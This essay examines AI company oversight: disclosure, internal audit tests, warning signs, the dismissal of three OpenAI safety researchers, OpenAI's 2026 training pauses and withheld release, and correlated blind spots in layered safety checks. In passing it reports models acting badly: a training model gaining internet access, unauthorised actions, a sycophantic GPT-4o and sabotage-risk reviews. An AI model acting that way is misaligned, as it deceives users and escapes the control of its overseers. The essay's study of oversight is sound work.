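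Companies can also stop cooperating. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (December 2025) welcomed five leading companies' participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them.

Evidence that disclosure makes companies behave more safely is harder to find. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad staff use. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before such use. The recommendation may have helped, but the attack on Hugging Face, also in July, is a much more likely reason.

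There is also evidence that publicity often isn't enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to the institute's experts. They did so while publishing longer frameworks and receiving regular grades, which let outsiders see the retreat but didn't stop it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the retreat as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

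Evidence from other industries gives mixed support for publication. Brokers may have become less optimistic because they had to publish the spread of their ratings, but falling share prices could also explain the change. Industrial plants in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly where they had reason to expect a penalty, and the honest reports there went to a regulator, not the public.

Disclosure is most likely to change an AI company's conduct when someone who reads it can impose consequences on the company. Large customers could refuse to renew a contract with a developer that won't disclose which reviews it skipped. A regulator has more reason than a customer to act on severe risks, and could respond to an unexplained exception by demanding the records behind it.

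## Checking that the safeguards work

A regulator who demands the records behind an exception has to know what to look for in them, and so does the company's board. Internal auditors in other industries have worked on this problem since the 1930s. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts their methods to AI developers. It builds on Schuett's argument that such companies need an internal audit unit as the third of their three lines of defense.

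An internal auditor checks whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it hadn't patched security flaws it knew about. An auditor who read only the policies could have given Equifax a good report.

### Four tests for an internal auditor

The simplest check is whether the company released the same version that it tested. The auditor compares the digital fingerprints of the tested and released files. Suppose the hypothetical company's specialists finish testing the coding agent on Monday, an engineer retrains it slightly on Wednesday to fix a bug, and the company releases it on Friday. The fingerprints won't match. The company should have repeated the tests after the retraining or released Monday's version.

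The fingerprint should also cover the agent's standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters. OpenAI first repaired the sycophantic GPT-4o by changing its system prompt, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would have stayed the same.

Next, the auditor looks for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a plan, as Gomez and colleagues suggest. The auditor needs to see the original plan, then the reviewers' objection, then what the company did next. If a chip shortage delayed a launch by three weeks, and the reviewers objected only in the second week, the safety rule probably didn't cause the delay.

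The auditor also compares each decision with the company's stated thresholds. This can uncover unrecorded exceptions and results suspiciously close to a limit. For example, if an update needs a review when it worsens a safety score by three points, and eight updates in a row worsen it by 2.9, someone may be adjusting the tests or splitting up the updates.

But the hypothetical company could pass this test even though its ten small updates together raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 2% to 12%, because no single update reached the trigger. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the thresholds are adequate as well as whether the company follows them.

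Finally, the auditor reads the unredacted minutes of the committees that approve models, lists every objection, and finds out whether anyone answered it before the model went ahead. At OpenAI in April 2025, an auditor could have asked who considered the expert testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off, and why the other test results outweighed it.

Staff may stop writing down their objections once they know auditors will read them, so auditors should interview people too. Schuett also suggests that auditors attend meetings. He worries that, because a pause would cost a developer so much, its staff may complete the steps in a safety framework without seriously considering whether to pause.

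All four tests depend on the company keeping its records. Gomez and colleagues wrote a hypothetical audit finding in which a company routinely deletes its conversation data before anyone can investigate an incident. An AI company should keep the evidence for each approval at least until the internal auditors have examined the period in which it was given.

### What internal audit can miss

Internal auditors report to the board, but they work in the same building as the executives they examine, and Schuett warns that executives often find informal ways to influence them. A chief executive can discourage the head of audit from examining launch decisions without ordering anyone to ignore a problem, by praising a thorough audit of office security and complaining about the cost of auditing launches. The board can make this harder by approving the audit plan itself and asking why any dangerous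 transition is missing from it.

Few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for technical work. The company can change this mix as it grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all of its internal audit work in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

Outside specialists don't help much if they have only what the company tells them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. A review like this can expose weak reasoning but is much less likely to expose a wrong answer from the company. Gomez and colleagues think auditors without technical access should offer only "limited assurance" and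 explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

Internal audits are also slow. The sample plan in Gomez and colleagues' paper allots 80 to 100 days to each one, and companies typically audit even high-risk areas only once a year. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about three between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest updating the plan during the year and, after serious incidents, carrying out quick reviews that take six to eight weeks. The company can automate some checks, such as comparing fingerprints, but someone then has to check the automated system.

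Schuett cites studies in other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Audit may not be the cause, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. There is even less evidence for AI developers. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little sign that anyone was examining these companies' governance, as opposed to their models and general security.

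### Signs of failure and their innocent explanations

A board can watch for some warning signs between audits, but each of them also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers refuse nothing for a year | Staff withdrew or repaired weak proposals first | Whether proposals changed after reviewers commented on them |
| Reviewers grant every exception | Staff ask only when they have a strong case, or the rule is too broad | Whether reviewers attached conditions, and whether one rule causes most of the requests |
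| Auditors finish after the release | The release was an urgent repair, or only a few people had access | How often this happens, and how many people were using the model by then |
| Evaluators move to product teams | They can find and fix faults sooner | Who can still refuse a release, and who decides their pay |

The hypothetical company might grant all six exceptions that its staff request in a year. If five of them concern the same rule, the company should probably rewrite the rule. If they concern six different rules and staff requested them all in the week before a launch, the reviewers may have stopped resisting pressure.

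If all four of the company's annual audits finish about three weeks after the release, the company is planning its launches without them. A single late audit is easy to excuse, because some changes are too urgent to wait for one. The withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, should not have been delayed six weeks for an auditor.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. The Next Web reports that it closed its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, before the disputed changes to its Preparedness team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its staff cuts as "streamlining" ahead of selling shares to the public.

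The number of teams a company closes is a poor measure of whether its safeguards remain in place. Suppose a company moves 12 of its 16 evaluators into product teams. The change may do more good than harm if the other four can still refuse a release and still report to someone outside the product division. But if those four now report to the head of product, the company no longer has evaluators who are independent of the product division.

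Warnings can also get lost in a reorganisation, because the people who raised a concern may no longer be responsible for pursuing it. After each reorganisation, an auditor should check that every unresolved finding has a new owner.

The order of events can help to distinguish a real failure from an innocent explanation. A year without refusals is ambiguous by itself, but it suggests failure much more strongly if the reviewers had refused two proposals a month until they moved to product teams.

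### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Auditors also depend on employees to tell them about undocumented problems. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* and credits the Wall Street Journal with the first report.

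On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company as calling their conduct a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not publicly say what each of them had done.

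CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI was responding to a letter to its safety oversight groups, which the researchers had posted online the day before. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

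Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's earlier communications about their dismissal had made other employees less willing to disagree openly.

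The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and it may be unable to describe a breach without revealing more of them. But a company under investigation also has an interest in controlling what its investigators learn. Both sides may also have acted in good faith, if the rules left room for disagreement about what an employee could tell METR.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could affect later audits. OpenAI employees who are unsure whether they may answer an evaluator's question now have a good reason to say nothing. OpenAI announced its pilots with embedded evaluators only a few weeks after the dismissals.

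Before an assessment begins, a company could give its staff and the assessors the same written list of what they may discuss. A named person could respond within a day to questions about anything not on the list. If the company later wanted to dismiss someone over contact with an assessor, a board committee could first examine the evidence and hear from the employee and the assessor. The committee could still approve the dismissal, but the employee's managers would no longer make the decision alone.

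Schuett suggests that whistleblowers could go to internal audit, which helps with confidentiality because the information stays inside the company. This would be less useful to someone in Korbak's position, whose job involved talking to outsiders, and it would be dangerous if executives controlled the audit unit. Employees therefore also need a way to reach the board directly.

An auditor can test a reporting channel by checking what happened to the people who used it. At the hypothetical company, the auditor could compare these employees' pay, promotions and departures over the next year with those of similar colleagues, and survey staff anonymously, as Boeing did. The number of reports alone is hard to interpret, because a fall from 12 to three could mean that the company has fixed its problems or that employees are afraid to report them.

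### OpenAI's decisions from August to November 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in these months, held back one model and released its successor. These decisions are a useful test of the safeguards because each one delayed the company or exposed it to risk.

**The August pause.** On 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until the company had more evidence from smaller runs.

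OpenAI paused training partly because its Preparedness Framework already required safeguards for a Critical model during development. But the attack had happened in July, before OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical, and much of its work during the pause addressed weaknesses that the attack had exposed. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough to stop training.

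eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. This is a reason to give the incident more of the credit than the gate. The decision to hold the largest run until there was better evidence is more encouraging, because OpenAI tied it to results instead of a date.

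OpenAI released Astra in early September, soon after confirming that it was Critical. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had deployed a model that, in the senator's words, it had acknowledged would be "less monitorable". OpenAI's framework allows the release of a dangerous model with sufficient safeguards, so the release alone doesn't prove that the gate failed. Outsiders would need to see the evidence for those safeguards to know whether OpenAI applied its rule properly.

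From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one in training had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring had detected the problem quickly, so a planned safeguard partly worked, but the company did not publish its guidelines for a gate on training runs until 28 September, during the pause.

Another possible explanation to rule out is that OpenAI paused training because it was short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had caused a shortage by 11 September, and that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, since it may be able to use some of the chips to serve customers. Nothing public suggests that this was OpenAI's motive,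 but an auditor could check what the chips were doing during the pause.

The best evidence that a release gate works is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. There is no public sign that an incident prompted the decision.

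The timing makes the decision harder to interpret. OpenAI confirmed it during the September pause and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it had unusually strong reasons to look careful. But the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI is a little less likely to have staged the announcement. A similar decision at a less sensitive time would be stronger evidence that the gate works without outside pressure.

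OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This could mean that its release check worked, stopping a faulty model and passing a repaired one, or that the company had lowered its standard. An auditor could tell which by running the same tests on GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model, and checking whether OpenAI had changed the pass mark in between. Other outsiders can test GPT-6.2 because it is on sale, but they can't compare it with the model that OpenAI never released.

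| Decision | What triggered it | Gate or incident? | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | The Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | Both, probably more the incident | OpenAI's announcement, but not the training records |
| September pause | A model in training reached the internet | Incident | OpenAI's account and dates, but not what its computers were doing |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Apparently the gate | That OpenAI didn't release it, but not how badly it failed |
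| Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's judgement that it was good enough | Apparently the gate | How the released model behaves, but not how much it improved on GPT-6.1 |

OpenAI's willingness to stop shows that its safeguards weren't purely decorative. But its planned gates were most convincing just before a public release. Incidents played a larger part in stopping training, when no customer or outside tester would normally have seen the model. Four decisions at one company can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest where an auditor should look first.

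Outsiders have had trouble getting the records. On 2 September, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested about incidents disclosed in July. METR, which OpenAI had invited, did examine many transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, though. A company may have good security reasons not to give its logs to a politician who might publish them. But it could still let an outside auditor confirm the dates of each pause, the jobs that stopped and the test results that allowed them to resume, without publishing the logs.

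### Why a fifth check may add very little

OpenAI checks its models in several ways. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this "defense in depth" and says the company stacks its measures so that one can catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss different faults.

Suppose a company has four checks, and each misses 30% of faults. If their mistakes are completely independent, the share of faults that gets past all four is

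0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081,

or 0.81%. All the figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates for AI companies.

Now suppose that 10% of faults are hidden from all four checks because the checks rely on the same company evidence. Each check still misses 30% of faults overall. Those 30 faults in every 100 now include the ten that are hidden, so the check misses only 20 of the other 90, or about 22%. If the checks are independent for those other faults, the share that gets past all four is

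0.10 + 0.90 × (0.20/0.90)⁴ ≈ 0.102,

or about 10.2%. Each check looks exactly as good as before when the company tests it alone, but together they miss more than 12 times as many faults.

At the hypothetical company, the specialists, the risk officer, the outside auditor and the internal auditor might all judge the coding agent from the same activity log. If that log omits one kind of server change, all four could miss it, however carefully they worked. Having a fifth person read the log wouldn't help, but an auditor who took records directly from the servers could find the change.

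| Arrangement | Faults missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| Four fully independent checks | 8 |
| Four checks that share the same blind spot | 102 |
| Five checks that share the same blind spot | 100 |
| Three checks that share the blind spot, and one with independent evidence | 33 |

The last row assumes that the independent check also misses 30% of faults, but is as likely to catch those in the other checks' blind spot as any others. Even if it missed 60%, the four checks together would miss about 66 faults, far fewer than five checks that share a blind spot would miss. A rather poor check can therefore be more useful than a good one if it uses different evidence.

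An outside assessor isn't automatically independent. OpenAI says that third-party assessments protect against "self-confirmation", and they can, because an outsider may question assumptions that the company takes for granted. But an outsider who relies on the company's answers shares some of its blind spots. An employee with direct access to the servers might have better evidence, but would also face more pressure to ignore what they found.

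Independent evidence can be expensive and may expose more secrets, so a company should first find out whether its four checks share a blind spot. It could secretly plant 50 faults in test versions of its model and count how many get past all four checks. The expected number is less than one if the checks are independent and miss faults at the rates above, and about five if they share the blind spot. If the checks seem independent, a fifth check of the same kind might be worthwhile, since it would cut the share of missed faults from 0.81% to 0.24%. If they seem to share a blind spot, the company should look for different evidence. However, the company can plant only faults that somebody has already thought of, so the real blind spot may be larger than the test suggests.
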